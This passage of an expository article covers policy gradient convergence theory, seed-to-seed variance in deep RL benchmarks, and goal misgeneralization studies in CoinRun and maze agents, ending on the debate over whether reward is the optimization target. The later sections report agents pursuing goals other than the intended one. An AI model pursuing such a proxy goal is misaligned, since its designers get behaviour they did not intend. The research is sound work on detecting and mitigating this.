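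where d(s) is the discounted share of time that the policy spends in state s. This share is positive because some runs start there, and a softmax probability is never exactly zero. If the policy is not optimal, the argument behind policy iteration guarantees a state in which some action has a positive advantage. So there is always an uphill direction. The proof also has to rule out a run that drifts forever towards a worse policy while the gradient fades, which is harder.

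*On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (Mei, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) added a convergence rate, proving that the shortfall after t steps is at most a constant divided by t. But that constant contains a factor of 1/c², where c is the lowest probability the policy gives the best action in any state at any time during training.

### Five thousand steps to find a better action

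The smallest task in which c matters has one state and two actions, with rewards of 1 and 0.9. If the policy chooses the better action with probability p, the average reward is 0.9 + 0.1p. The gradient is then p(1 − 0.9 − 0.1p) = 0.1p(1 − p) for the better action's stored number and −0.1p(1 − p) for the worse one's. A step of size 1 therefore raises the better action's number by 0.2p(1 − p) relative to the other.

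The softmax multiplies by p(1 − p) again when it turns this difference into a change of probability. When p is small, the result is

change in p per step ≈ 2 × gap × p²

where the gap between the rewards is 0.1. Dividing both sides by p² shows that 1/p falls by about 2 × gap at each step. It has to fall from 1/(starting probability) to 2, and the 2 is negligible if the better action starts out rare. The number of steps to even odds is therefore about

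1/(2 × gap × starting probability)

Starting from a probability of 0.001, this gives 5,000 steps, compared with 5,064 without the approximation. Starting from a probability of one in a million, it takes about 5 million steps.

After half of the 5,000 steps, p is still below 0.002, but it later climbs from 0.1 to 0.5 in only 66 steps. The average reward rises from 0.9001 to only about 0.9005 in the first 4,000 steps, so an engineer looking at the curve could easily conclude that training had finished. Each step follows the exact gradient of expected reward, yet the agent picks the worse action more than 99% of the time for about the first 4,500 steps.

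An agent that starts with equal probabilities for two actions avoids the wait, but adding a third action can bring it back. Mei and colleagues tried three actions with rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0.1 and starting probabilities of 1%, 5% and 94%. At first the average reward is far below both 1 and 0.9, so both good actions become more likely, and the 0.9 action gains faster because the policy chooses it more often. By the time the worst action has become rare, the policy mostly chooses the second-best. With a step size of 0.4, it took more than 7,000 steps to move away from that action. When they swapped the first two starting probabilities, the policy was close to optimal after 100 steps.

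A common remedy is to add an entropy bonus, which rewards the agent for keeping its choices random. Mei and colleagues proved that this makes convergence exponentially fast, but to a policy that differs from the optimal one. In the two-action task, a bonus of 0.1 times the entropy cuts the wait from about 5,000 steps to about 770, but the agent settles on choosing the better action only 73% of the time.

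### A chain in which each delay lengthens the next

Mei and colleagues showed that if a one-state task starts with all actions equally likely, the best action only ever gains probability. This does not carry over to tasks with many states. Li, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*, constructed tasks with at most three actions per state in which the program has exact gradients, starts runs in every state equally often and begins with uniform action probabilities. With S states and step size η, it still needs at least

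(c₁/η) × S^(2^(c₂/(1 − γ)))

steps to bring the average shortfall down to 0.07, in a task where the best returns from the main states are close to 1. Here c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. The exponent of S itself grows exponentially with 1/(1 − γ).

The main states form a chain. In each one, the best action moves the agent down the chain towards a reward of nearly 1, while the other actions give a reward of about a half, mostly at once. Moving down the chain is worth little until the agent has learned to act well in the later states. Until then, the gradient lowers the best action's probability, which is correct for the current policy. By the time the policy improves in the later states, the best action has become rare, and the same kind of wait follows as in the two-action task.

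A longer wait also gives the next state's best action more time to become rare. Li and colleagues show that, ignoring constants, a state's learning time is at least the 1.5th power of the learning time two states earlier. If an early state takes 1,000 steps, the lower bounds for the states two, four and six places later are about 32,000, 5.6 million and 13 billion steps.

The theorem doesn't give a number of steps for any particular task, because Li and colleagues leave the constants unspecified. It also requires the number of states to be at least a constant times 1/(1 − γ)⁶, which is 10¹² at γ = 0.99. A typical task may be much easier than this chain, but the theorem shows that convergence with exact gradients can be too slow to be useful in practice, even from a fair start.

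The *natural policy gradient* largely removes these waits, at least when the gradient is exact. It corrects for the softmax shrinking changes to rare actions. In the two-action task, it adds each action's reward to that action's stored number, so the difference between the two numbers grows by 0.1 per step whatever the probabilities are. Reaching even odds from 0.001 takes 70 steps instead of about 5,000, and from one in a million it takes 139. Agarwal and colleagues proved that reducing the shortfall to ε takes at most 2/((1 − γ)²ε) steps, however many states there are. At γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, the bound is 20,000 steps. Li and colleagues note that TRPO and PPO build on this method.

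### When samples replace the exact gradient

A real program has to estimate the gradient from the actions it tries. When p is 0.001 in the two-action task, the exact plain gradient raises the difference between the stored numbers by 0.0002 per step. Sampling one action per step gives the same average change, but about one step in a thousand raises the difference by 2, and the others each lower it by 0.0018.

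With the plain method, if the program keeps trying the worse action, each try lowers p by less than the last. After n such tries, p is roughly 1/(1.8n) when n is large. These probabilities sum to infinity, so despite the noise, the program is certain to try the better action again eventually.

The sampled natural gradient has no such protection. It adds the reward, divided by the action's probability, to the number for the action it has just tried, and leaves the other number alone. Every try of the worse action therefore adds at least 0.9 to that action's number and cuts the odds of the better one by at least 59%. If the program keeps trying the worse action, its chances of trying the better one shrink so fast that their sum is finite, and it may never try the better one again. With even odds at the start and a step size of 1, there is a 39% chance that it picks the worse action every time.

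Chung and colleagues had proved that permanent failure is possible with two actions. In *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* (2021), Mei, Dai and colleagues extended the result to any number of actions and introduced the *committal rate* to explain it. Suppose an algorithm happens to sample the same action at every step. Its committal rate for that action is the largest α for which the total probability of all other actions falls at least as fast as 1/t^α. An algorithm is certain to reach the optimum only if its committal rate is at most 1 for every inferior action. The rate is exactly 1 for the plain softmax gradient and infinite for the natural gradient.

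They also proved a trade-off for a broad class of algorithms that have no outside information about which action is best. If such an algorithm is certain to reach the optimum, its shortfall shrinks no faster than 1/t, and if it can converge faster, it risks settling on a worse action. A reasonable response to that risk is to run the algorithm several times and keep the best result. If each run failed 40% of the time, five independent runs would all fail about 1% of the time.

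Mei and colleagues suggest that this explains why algorithms such as TRPO and PPO give different results with different random seeds. The explanation is plausible but incomplete. Their analysis assumes rewards without noise, and they leave open the effect of PPO's limited updates. TRPO and PPO also use advantages instead of raw rewards. This matters because both rewards in the two-action task are positive, so the natural gradient reinforces whichever action the policy samples. If the program first subtracts the policy's current average reward, the worse action gets a negative score, and sampling it makes it less likely.

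*The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) proves that subtracting this average can guarantee that the sampled natural gradient converges to an optimal policy, again with noiseless rewards. The baseline's effect on commitment may be more important than the reduction in variance that textbooks usually use to justify it. A real program has to estimate the average, though. If its estimate in the two-action task is 0.8, trying the worse action still reinforces that action.

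### What a network loses

The argument that a tabular policy always has an uphill direction assumes that one state's probabilities can change without affecting another's. With shared weights, improvements in different states can conflict, which can create real local optima.

Suppose a run starts in one of two rooms with equal probability and ends when the agent presses a button. The left button gives a reward of 1 in the first room, the right button gives a reward of 2 in the second, and the other buttons give nothing. A tabular policy learns the rewarded button in each room and averages 1.5. Suppose instead that the policy has a single weight w. The softmax score for "left" is w in the first room and w + 4 in the second, and the score for "right" is always zero.

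At w = 0 the agent presses left half the time in the first room and 98% of the time in the second. The second room's probabilities are so lopsided that they barely change with w, so the first room determines the direction of the gradient and w rises. The policy approaches "always left", which averages 0.5. "Always right" would average 1, but small gradient steps cannot reach it because w would have to pass through values near −1.5, where the average is only 0.17.

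A larger network could treat the two rooms separately, which may be part of why large networks often train well. But there is no general guarantee. Agarwal and colleagues point out that a restricted class of policies may not contain an optimal one, in which case training can do no better than the best policy in the class.

For the natural policy gradient with weighted sums of features, they bound the loss that remains after unlimited steps and data. Leaving out constants, the bound is √(Dε/(1 − γ)³), where ε is the average squared error of the best fit to the values and D measures how much more often an optimal policy visits some state than training runs start there. At γ = 0.99, a typical error of 0.01 (ε = 0.0001) gives a bound of 10 if D is 1, its smallest possible value, compared with 198 for policy iteration with a largest error of 0.01. An engineer can also estimate the average error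 from data, unlike the largest error over all states. But if D is 100, the bound rises to 100 and guarantees nothing.

### Three causes of a flat learning curve

A flat learning curve below the optimum can have quite different causes, and they call for different remedies.

| Cause | Effect of a small change to the policy | Effect of more training steps | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local optimum | No small change raises the return | None, if the steps are small | "Always left" in the two rooms |
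| Plateau | The right change raises the return very slightly | The program escapes eventually | Two actions, with the better one at 0.001 |
| Lack of exploration | The right change may raise the return, but the data do not show it | Little or none without new kinds of data | A sampled natural gradient that no longer tries the better action |

The car in the valley belongs in two rows. A slight acceleration costs energy without getting the car to the flag, so standing still is a local optimum for runs that begin in the valley. But the car usually ended up standing still because it had not found the flag early enough. If some runs began just below the flag, a single push would earn the reward, and with a tabular policy the improvement could spread backwards from there. This is why the convergence theorem requires runs to start in every state. Mei and colleagues (2020) give a task in which no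 run starts in one of the states, and the gradient for that state is then always zero.

Henderson and colleagues call the swimmer's flailing a local optimum. Their video shows that the robot is not swimming, but not whether a small change to the network's weights would raise the return. To find out, an engineer could perturb the weights in many directions and measure the return each time, or continue training from a pose in the middle of a proper stroke. Either way, the flailing policy is not optimal, even though its return is higher than PPO's average.

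## Simulated robots: one algorithm, many random seeds

Henderson and colleagues also used TRPO to train HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, ten times with the same code and hyperparameters, changing only the random seed. They split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group. The two resulting learning curves looked as if they came from different algorithms. A t-test, which compares the gap between two averages with the variation inside each group, gave t = −9.09 and p = 0.0016. Read in the usual way, this means that chance would produce such a large gap about once in 600 comparisons.

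Yet both groups come from the same algorithm, so the difference between them can only be due to chance. Ten runs can be split into two groups of five in only 126 ways, so even the most lopsided split has a 0.8% chance of occurring, five times the p-value. A researcher who had run a new algorithm on one set of five seeds and an old algorithm on the other could have reported a highly significant improvement that did not exist.

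Islam, Gomrokchi and colleagues had already reported this result in *Reproducibility of Benchmarked Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks for Continuous Control* (2017), along with the same test on the one-legged hopper. The two groups of hopper runs did not differ significantly (t = 2.22, p = 0.18), but the hopper's returns varied more than HalfCheetah's, with a standard deviation of about 800 around an average of 2,421, compared with 444 around 5,011. They also noticed that several well-known codebases included a routine for finding the best random seed.

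Graphics processors can introduce small differences even between runs with the same seed, so the seed may not explain all the variation in such experiments. Haridevan, Kang and Shan (2026), in *GzDRL*, avoided this problem with a simulator whose runs repeat exactly. They used PPO to train a simulated drone to hover. Five runs with the same seed produced identical networks, each with a return of 18.43. Five runs with different seeds averaged 18.08, with a standard deviation of 1.27 (7% of the average), so the seed alone caused the spread in this experiment.

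### A larger network and a different codebase

Henderson and colleagues also varied the hyperparameters one at a time. When they changed PPO's policy network from two hidden layers of 64 units each to layers of 400 and 300 units, the average return over five runs fell from 2,201 to −1,180 on HalfCheetah, where standing still would score about zero, and from 2,790 to 61 on Hopper.

The larger network failed despite its greater capacity. On average, each update changed its policy 33.5 times as much as the smaller network's, measured by KL divergence. PPO's clipping doesn't put a hard limit on such changes. Henderson and colleagues suggest that the larger network may need a different clipping range or step size. The larger Atari networks may have diverged more often for a similar reason.

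Islam and colleagues tried three network designs on HalfCheetah with TRPO and DDPG, and the same 400-and-300 design performed best. An engineer therefore has to consider the algorithm and its other settings when choosing a network size.

Even the name of an algorithm does not fully specify it. Henderson and colleagues ran three public implementations of TRPO with the same hyperparameters and obtained these average returns:

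| Implementation | HalfCheetah | Hopper |
|---|---|---|
| Original code | 1,939 | 2,674 |
| rllab | 834 | 1,303 |
| OpenAI Baselines | 205 | 2,828 |

The implementations differ in details that papers often omit, such as the optimizer that fits the value estimates. The implementation with the lowest score on HalfCheetah has the highest on Hopper, so none is the worst on both tasks. A new method that scores 1,000 on HalfCheetah would look excellent compared with OpenAI Baselines but poor compared with the original code.

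### What a handful of runs can hide

Researchers use few seeds because training takes a lot of computation. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) report in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* that five runs on each of about 50 Atari games took more than 1,000 days of GPU time. They therefore studied a smaller benchmark, Atari 100k, which has 26 games and allows two to three hours of play on each. They trained five algorithms 100 times each, then repeatedly drew small sets of those runs to see what a paper with only three or five runs might have reported.

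The usual summary was the median score across the games, which varied widely from one small set of runs to another. The reported order of at least one pair of published algorithms may be wrong. The median is also biased when there are few runs. For the algorithm SPR, the expected medians with five runs and with 100 runs differed by 0.03, on a scale where 1 is human performance. That is more than a third of SPR's average improvement of 0.08 over a rival.

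Agarwal and colleagues found that a reliable median needed 50 to 100 runs, more than the 20 or 30 that many researchers believed were enough. Even when they compared SPR with itself, using two sets of 100 runs, the results could differ by 20%.

Part of the trouble is that some papers report the highest score reached during training, while others report the score at the end. This difference made an algorithm called CURL look better than an older one, DER, but when Agarwal and colleagues scored both the same way, DER was probably better. Henderson and colleagues also found papers that reported only the best few of several runs.

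Agarwal and colleagues recommend giving a range of plausible values for the average and replacing the median with the interquartile mean, which discards the lowest and highest quarters of the scores and averages the rest. The interquartile mean needs fewer runs than the median, but it can hide failures. If one run in five fails completely on a single task, the interquartile mean for that task leaves out every failure. Agarwal and colleagues therefore also recommend plotting the whole distribution of scores.

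Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, explain how to choose the number of runs before an experiment. By the standard calculation, an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the 5% significance level requires about

runs per algorithm = 15.7 × (σ/Δ)²

where σ is the standard deviation between runs and Δ is the true difference between the algorithms' averages. Halving the difference quadruples the number of runs. With five runs per algorithm, a researcher can reliably detect only differences of about 1.8 standard deviations or more. The problem extends to language models, for which *What Broke & Why* (2026) puts the cost of confirming a gain of two percentage points at about 99 runs per method.

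### A hundred runs on each task

Training more agents gives a more precise estimate of average performance but does not reduce the variation between agents. Tanaka and Mahmood (2026) measured this variation in *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained PPO and soft actor-critic (SAC), an off-policy method with an entropy bonus, 100 times on each of 59 simulated control tasks. They also trained TD-MPC and its successor TD-MPC2 100 times on each of 48 of these tasks. These two methods learn a model of the task, use it to plan a few steps ahead, and rely on a value estimate beyond those steps.

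Their measure of variation is

spread = (95th percentile − 5th percentile) / (highest possible score − lowest possible score)

On the 48 shared tasks, scores can range from 0 to 1,000. If the 5th-percentile run scores 300 and the 95th-percentile run scores 700, the spread is 40%. Some of the other tasks have no known limits, so Tanaka and Mahmood used the highest and lowest returns they observed. A run's score is its average return over all of training, so an agent that learns late scores lower than one that learns early, even if both end up equally good. Tanaka and Mahmood also calculated the spread for the last 100,000 steps alone.

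| Algorithm | Steps per run | Median score, as a share of the maximum | Spread over the whole run | Spread over the last 100,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 10 million | 29% | 29% | 33% |
| SAC | 1 million | 26% | 20% | 25% |
| TD-MPC | 500,000 | 40% | 12% | 11% |
| TD-MPC2 | 500,000 | 41% | 18% | 17% |

The median scores are averages over all 48 tasks, but the spreads are averages over only 21. Tanaka and Mahmood left out any task on which at least one algorithm's 95th-percentile run scored below 200, because runs that all fail have similar scores and would make the algorithm look steady. TD-MPC fell below that threshold on 17 of the 48 tasks and PPO on 26. TD-MPC's small spread was therefore measured only on tasks that it can learn.

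Algorithms whose scores vary less between runs also take fewer runs to compare. PPO's average standard deviation was about 11% of the score range, so detecting a difference of five percentage points between two algorithms as variable as PPO would take about 79 runs of each. For two algorithms as variable as TD-MPC, whose standard deviation was about 4%, it would take 11 runs of each.

Averages hide the worst failures. In the task "pendulum-swingup", where the agent has to swing a pendulum upright, about 30% of the PPO runs failed, with scores near zero. As a simplified example, suppose 30 runs score 0 and 70 score 800. The average is 560, which no run scored. The standard deviation is 367, so the usual band of one standard deviation either side of the average runs from 193 to 927 and excludes every failure. The range from the 5th to the 95th percentile runs from 0 to 800, or 80% of the maximum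 score of 1,000, and includes the failures. A researcher who trained only five agents would have a 17% chance of seeing no failures.

The pendulum is an extreme case, but results often do not follow a bell curve. Only about 32% of the PPO and SAC results were compatible with one in a standard normality test. Colas and colleagues warn that a statistical test's error rates can be inaccurate when its assumptions do not hold, so the calculated numbers of runs are only a rough guide.

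Tanaka and Mahmood also tested whether normalisation makes runs more alike. They applied layer normalisation, scaled the output of the last hidden layer to a fixed length, or did both. With PPO, these changes generally narrowed the spread or raised the typical score. With SAC, the spread mostly stayed the same or grew. They kept the default hyperparameters throughout, so SAC might still benefit from normalisation with different settings.

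In a comparison on five Atari games, DQN's median score was 23% of the range. The median for Rainbow, which adds prioritised replay, three-step targets and other refinements to DQN, was 57%. The spreads were similar, at 17% for DQN and 14% for Rainbow, but Rainbow's 5th-percentile runs averaged 49%, well above the 28% for DQN's 95th-percentile runs. A few seeds would probably be enough to show that Rainbow is better, even though both algorithms' scores vary a great deal.

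For comparison, Tanaka and Mahmood trained networks to classify images and detect objects, again with 100 runs per task. The spread was at most 5%, and no run collapsed. They consider 5% a reasonable target for reinforcement learning, but even TD-MPC's spread is twice that. The comparison is loose, because a percentage of classification accuracy is not the same as a percentage of possible return. A plausible reason for the larger spread in reinforcement learning is that an agent's early policy determines what data it collects, so a small initial difference can grow, whereas an image classifier trains on the same pictures whatever mistakes it makes early on.

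### Settings that suit one task and spoil another

An engineer who moves an algorithm to a new task may have to tune it again. DQN has 16 hyperparameters and Rainbow has 25, even without those that describe the network, by the count of Adkins, Bowling and White (2024), in *A Method for Evaluating Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Reinforcement Learning*. They define an algorithm's sensitivity as the difference between two averages over a set of tasks:

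sensitivity = average score with the best settings for each task − average score with the best single setting for all tasks

They first rescale the scores so that tasks are comparable. Suppose one setting scores 1.0 on HalfCheetah and 0.2 on Swimmer, another scores 0.3 and 1.0, and a compromise scores 0.8 on both. Tuning separately for each task averages 1.0 and the compromise averages 0.8, so the sensitivity is the difference, 0.2. In their PPO experiments, one of 625 settings was near the top on HalfCheetah but did poorly on Swimmer, while another was in the top quarter on both.

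Adkins and colleagues applied this measure to several versions of PPO in more than 4.3 million training runs. They tested normalising the network's inputs, the value targets and the advantages, which researchers often recommend to make tuning easier. The methods that raised PPO's tuned score also raised its sensitivity, and the others had little effect on the score. Some published improvements may therefore come partly from more tuning for each task.

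This is compatible with Tanaka and Mahmood's finding that normalisation narrows PPO's spread across seeds, since an algorithm can give consistent results across seeds and still need new settings for every task. Tanaka and Mahmood normalised the layers inside the network and compared seeds at one setting, while Adkins and colleagues normalised other quantities and compared settings across tasks.

### What the spread says about optimality

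A Q-table that meets the conditions of Watkins and Dayan's theorem converges to Q*, which depends only on the task and the discount factor. The seed and the choice of step sizes that satisfy those conditions can affect a run's path and speed, but not the limiting values. If two actions are equally good, different runs may settle on different policies with equal returns.

For a given task and distribution of starting states, the highest possible expected return is a single number. So if two agents trained on the same task have different expected returns, at least one of them is not optimal, and we can tell this without knowing the optimum. On pendulum-swingup, the roughly 30% of PPO agents that failed are therefore not optimal, but some of the others might be.

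The theorem does not cover neural networks or runs of finite length, so the spread does not refute it. A tabular program's results also vary with the seed if it stops early. In the two-state task, about 8% of epsilon-greedy runs would still not have tried "go" after 50 decisions in which "stay" had the higher estimated value, although all of them would eventually learn to prefer "go".

Some of the differences between simulated robots may also be differences in learning speed. PPO's spread was still 33% in the last 100,000 of ten million steps, so its runs had not reached similar scores. The spread for the whole run was lower, at 29%, but that figure includes the early period when most agents score badly, so the comparison does not show that the runs were moving apart. Only longer training could show whether the low-scoring runs were learning slowly or were stuck.

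Disagreement between seeds is at least a warning, but agreement is much weaker evidence because every run may have found the same poor policy. Ten simulated swimmers that all swam poorly and earned the same return would have a spread of zero. Rawat warns that reinforcement learning algorithms can converge to suboptimal policies without any diagnostic sign.

Most of the PPO agents trained on the pendulum learned a high-return policy, but some did not, so high return is not a property of PPO itself. An engineer who installs one of these agents needs to measure that agent's own return, because the average over seeds may not match any of the trained agents.

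## CoinRun: high reward in training, another goal in new levels

Even an agent's measured return can be a poor predictor of how it will act in new situations. In the simple platform game CoinRun, for example, the player starts at the left end of a level and has to get past lava and monsters to reach a coin, which is the only source of reward and always lies at the right end.

In *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Koch, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent with PPO for 200 million steps on 100,000 computer-generated levels of this game. They then put it in levels where the coin was at a random but reachable spot. The agent still dodged the obstacles, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level and collected the coin only when it ran into it by chance.

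The final version of their paper, from 2022, calls this *goal misgeneralization*, where an agent keeps its skills in new situations but pursues a goal other than the intended one. A system has a goal in this behavioural sense if describing it as pursuing that goal helps to predict what it does, whether or not the network represents the goal. An agent that simply falls into the lava in new levels shows a failure of capability instead.

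### How often the agent gets the coin

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, repeated the training and tested the agent in 50,000 levels with moved coins. It got the coin in 59.13% of them, only slightly more often than a program that moves right, sometimes jumping, without looking at the screen, which got it in 55.50%. Armstrong and colleagues think the trained agent's small advantage may come entirely from avoiding monsters, lava and dead ends. In one level, the trained agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it.

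Their paper also promotes a proprietary method from their company, Aligned AI. The method used images from the new levels, without rewards, to produce two candidate goals, the coin and the right end of the level. A person picked the coin, and after further training in the new levels the agent got it 71.70% of the time. Outsiders can't easily check a proprietary algorithm, but the figures for the ordinary agent don't depend on it.

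Koch and colleagues also trained agents with the coin placed at random in 2, 3, 6 or 11% of the levels. Even at 2%, the agents ran past the coin to the end about a third as often as agents trained with the coin always at the end, although they died or got stuck more often. They had little incentive to change, because an agent that runs right already gets about 59% of moved coins. At 2%, going after the other 41% could raise its success rate in training by at most 0.02 × 41, or 0.8 percentage points.

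*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports an independent replication in which agents trained with coins spread over only the rightmost 20% of the level could find coins anywhere in it.

### Entries that a table would leave blank

A table has separate entries for a level with the coin in the middle and the same level with the coin at the end. A Q-learning program trained only with the coin at the end would never update the entries for levels with moved coins, so its moves there would be arbitrary and it would probably die at the first obstacle. This is consistent with Watkins and Dayan's theorem, which requires every entry to be updated infinitely often. If the coin were moved in even one training level in a million, and all those levels kept recurring, the theorem would apply to them too, and the greedy policy would eventually go for the coin.

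Unlike a table, a network gives an output even for states it never encountered in training. The same weights that let the agent cross new levels also determine where it goes in them. On the training levels, "go to the coin", "go to the end wall" and "keep moving right" all lead to the same place, and no convergence theorem determines which of these rules the network will follow elsewhere. That depends on its inductive biases, the tendencies of the network and the training method to favour some solutions over others that fit equally well. Koch and colleagues suspect that the agent learned to move right because that is such a simple rule for choosing actions.

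The CoinRun agent's policy therefore earns a high return on its training levels, and is perhaps nearly optimal there, but it is not optimal for the wider task in which coins can be anywhere.

### When the telling levels are rare

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) studied training in which some levels distinguish the intended goal from a wrong one. Let α be the share of such levels, and scale returns to lie between 0 and 1. A policy that pursues the wrong goal everywhere loses at most 1 in each of these levels and nothing in the others, so its average loss in training is at most α. If α is no larger than ε, and training can stop at any policy within ε of the best possible return, then it can stop at the policy that pursues the wrong goal.

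The loss after training can be far larger. Suppose α is 0.01 and the agent later meets only distinguishing levels, in each of which the policy loses more than 0.9. The policy was within 0.01 of the optimum in training but is now more than 0.9 below it. The theorem proves that such a policy exists, but it doesn't prove that training will find it.

If ε is zero, as it is with a table and endless visits, any positive α rules the policy out. With a network and finite training, the size of α matters. Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained PPO agents on three small grid tasks and found that in two of them the agents kept pursuing the wrong goal until about 10% of the training levels distinguished the goals. In the third, 1% was enough. The 2% that helped so much in CoinRun therefore can't be assumed to be enough for other tasks.

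One remedy is to let a second program choose the training levels, looking for those with the highest *regret*, the gap between the best possible return and the agent's return. Suppose the agent can use the best policy in each level. Then a policy whose largest regret is within ε of the minimum has a return within ε of the best on every mixture of those levels. This guarantee resembles the tabular one in that training can no longer miss the levels that would reveal a wrong goal. It also assumes that the reward in those levels is correct.

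Existing methods only approximate this. In a maze where the cheese was in one corner in 99% of levels, they produced agents that went for the cheese, while ordinary training did not. But a method has to find or generate one of the rare levels and then estimate the best possible return there. In a task with keys and chests, one version's estimates were so poor that it did worse than ordinary training.

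### Corners, colours and keys

Koch and colleagues found the same kind of failure in three other tasks.

| Task | In training | In testing | Behaviour in testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze with cheese | The cheese is always in the top right corner | The cheese can be anywhere | The agent goes to the top right corner |
| Maze with a gem | The reward is at a yellow gem | There is a yellow star and a red gem | The agent almost always goes to the star |
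| Keys and chests | Opening a chest earns a reward, and there are twice as many chests as keys | There are twice as many keys as chests | The agent collects all the keys before it opens the last chests |

In the third task, every key was useful in training, so hoarding keys worked well. In testing, half of them were useless, and fetching them delayed the reward. The agent sometimes spent the rest of a run trying to collect the keys shown in its inventory at the top of the screen.

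Agents' apparent preference for colour over shape in the gem maze is fragile. In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) trained over 1,000 agents in simplified mazes. In one experiment, they trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line, then offered each a choice between a yellow gem and a line of another colour. Most took the gem over a red line, but many took a green line over the gem.

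Much of the apparent preference for colour came from which colour channel an agent happened to rely on. The network receives images as separate red, green and blue channels, and yellow appears in both red and green, so an agent can learn to find the yellow line through either. An agent that relies on the green channel will also respond to a green line. On black backgrounds, an agent's choice between a red and a green line accounted for 56% of the variation in its choice between a yellow gem and a red line.

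Only the random seed differed between these agents. Most of them reached an object quickly, so their skill was intact, but they chose different objects. The spread of training returns, as measured in simulated robots, would not reveal this kind of variation, because agents trained with different seeds can earn similar returns and still act differently when the situation changes.

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, looked for patterns in such choices. They trained 108 agents in mazes that each contained one object with a fixed colour and shape. Twelve agents had the same goal object throughout training, and the other 96 had a second goal object in a second stage. They then tested every agent with all 276 pairs drawn from 24 objects.

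For each agent they fitted one score per object, with higher scores for objects it tended to choose. These scores correctly predicted the more frequent choice in 89.73% of the pairs left out of the fitting. The agents' preferences were largely consistent, though training had not required them to rank objects. Shape generally mattered more than colour, the reverse of what Koch and colleagues saw in the gem maze.

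The first goal also continued to affect behaviour. After three million steps of training on a second object, agents still tended to pursue features of the first. When the two objects shared a feature, reversing the order of the stages could change the final preferences considerably. If a Q-table converged in the second stage, its values would not depend on the first. Brown and Young could predict much of the networks' behaviour from their training history with a small model. The networks' generalization therefore has regularities, but finding them required testing agents.

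### Looking inside the agents

PPO trains a value estimate alongside the policy and uses it to guide the policy's updates. Koch and colleagues examined the CoinRun agent's value estimate across 950 images. It was much higher near the end of a level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no discernible difference.

They then made the end wall permeable. The value estimate was highest just in front of the wall, but the agent walked through it and kept moving right in all 114 cases in which it reached the wall. The policy's apparent goal is therefore better described as moving right than as getting to the end of the level. Neither the policy nor the value estimate followed the coin.

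Other researchers had studied an agent trained on ordinary CoinRun, and its value estimate had appeared to respond to the coin. When Koch's team put that agent in levels where the coin had been moved, it also ran past the coin. Researchers who analyze only the training levels can easily mistake a response to the coin's usual location for a response to the coin itself.

The most detailed look inside such a network is *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023). It studies one of the cheese-maze networks, which has 3.5 million parameters and was trained with the cheese anywhere in a five-by-five area in the top right corner. In about 5,000 test mazes where the routes to the cheese and the corner split at a junction, the network went to the cheese 71.4% of the time, so it had not simply learned to go to the corner.

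Mini and colleagues could predict the agent's choice with 82.4% accuracy from three distances, such as the straight-line distance between the junction and the cheese. Always guessing "cheese" would have been right 71.4% of the time. The agent was more likely to go for the cheese when it was close in a straight line, even after the researchers allowed for the length of the path.

About halfway through the network, 11 of the 128 channels track where the cheese is. To test whether the agent uses these channels, researchers replaced their activity with activity recorded in another maze. When the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, the most likely move at the junction changed in 40% of cases, compared with 11% when it was in the same place. Setting one of the 32,768 activations at that depth to a high value often sent the agent towards the corresponding part of the maze. Moving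 the cheese itself worked better, so the network must have other ways of tracking it.

So this network contains something like a representation of a goal, which is to reach the cheese, and that goal competes with reaching a corner. But Mini and colleagues were looking for a representation of cheese, so their results don't show whether the network also represents reward.

With a simpler policy, an engineer can sometimes find the problem by reading the policy before any test. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes an agent whose policy is a decision tree, trained with the goal and some lava in fixed positions. The tree's rules showed that the agent had not learned to look for the goal. When the goal or the lava moved, the agent got stuck, so this was at least partly a failure of capability.

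### Did the agent maximize the reward it was given?

Koch and colleagues acknowledge that it may seem unreasonable to expect an agent to single out the coin when the coin was always at the end of the level in training. A critic could add that the agent did maximize the reward it was given, and that only its designers intended a different goal.

Much of this is right for ordinary CoinRun. A reward for touching the coin and a reward for reaching the end would have produced the same training data, so no learning algorithm could have told them apart from that data. Optimization may have worked well. An agent that went to the coin when it was moved would have had the same evidence but more suitable biases. Calling the behavior "misgeneralization" also means judging it by what the agent's designers intended.

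But people usually call the agent a reward maximizer to predict what it will do next. In the new levels, the coin is still the only source of reward, yet the agent doesn't go to it. We could say instead that the agent maximizes a reward for reaching the end, but we would be choosing that reward after watching it. The training record was equally consistent with going to the coin, going to the wall and moving right, and even going to the wall turned out not to describe the policy correctly. Since we can adjust the reward to fit any of these outcomes, calling the agent a reward maximizer doesn't help us predict which one will occur.

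The objection also doesn't apply when the training reward distinguishes between the goals. In two of Abdel Sadek and colleagues' tasks, 1% of training levels did so, but at the end of training the agents still pursued the wrong goal in such levels, even though the reward favoured the other one.

The CoinRun result does not rule out that the agent aims at reward in some sense. An agent that sought reward but mistook the right-hand side of the level for its source would behave in the same way. Even with that aim, this network couldn't turn back in response to getting no reward at the end of the level, because it receives one image at a time, with no memory of earlier ones and no reward among its inputs.

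## The dispute over "Reward is not the optimization target"

Reward affected the CoinRun network only during training, when PPO used it to update the network's weights. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alex Turner argues that because reward works this way, reinforcement learning does not usually produce agents that pursue reward.

The third meaning of "reward maximizer", a reward optimizer that reliably chooses reward over the task, comes from this essay. Turner adds that such an agent earns a lot of reward. He expects capable agents to care about reward weakly at most and says strong reward-seeking is not "the overdetermined default outcome", but he doesn't claim that reward optimizers are impossible.

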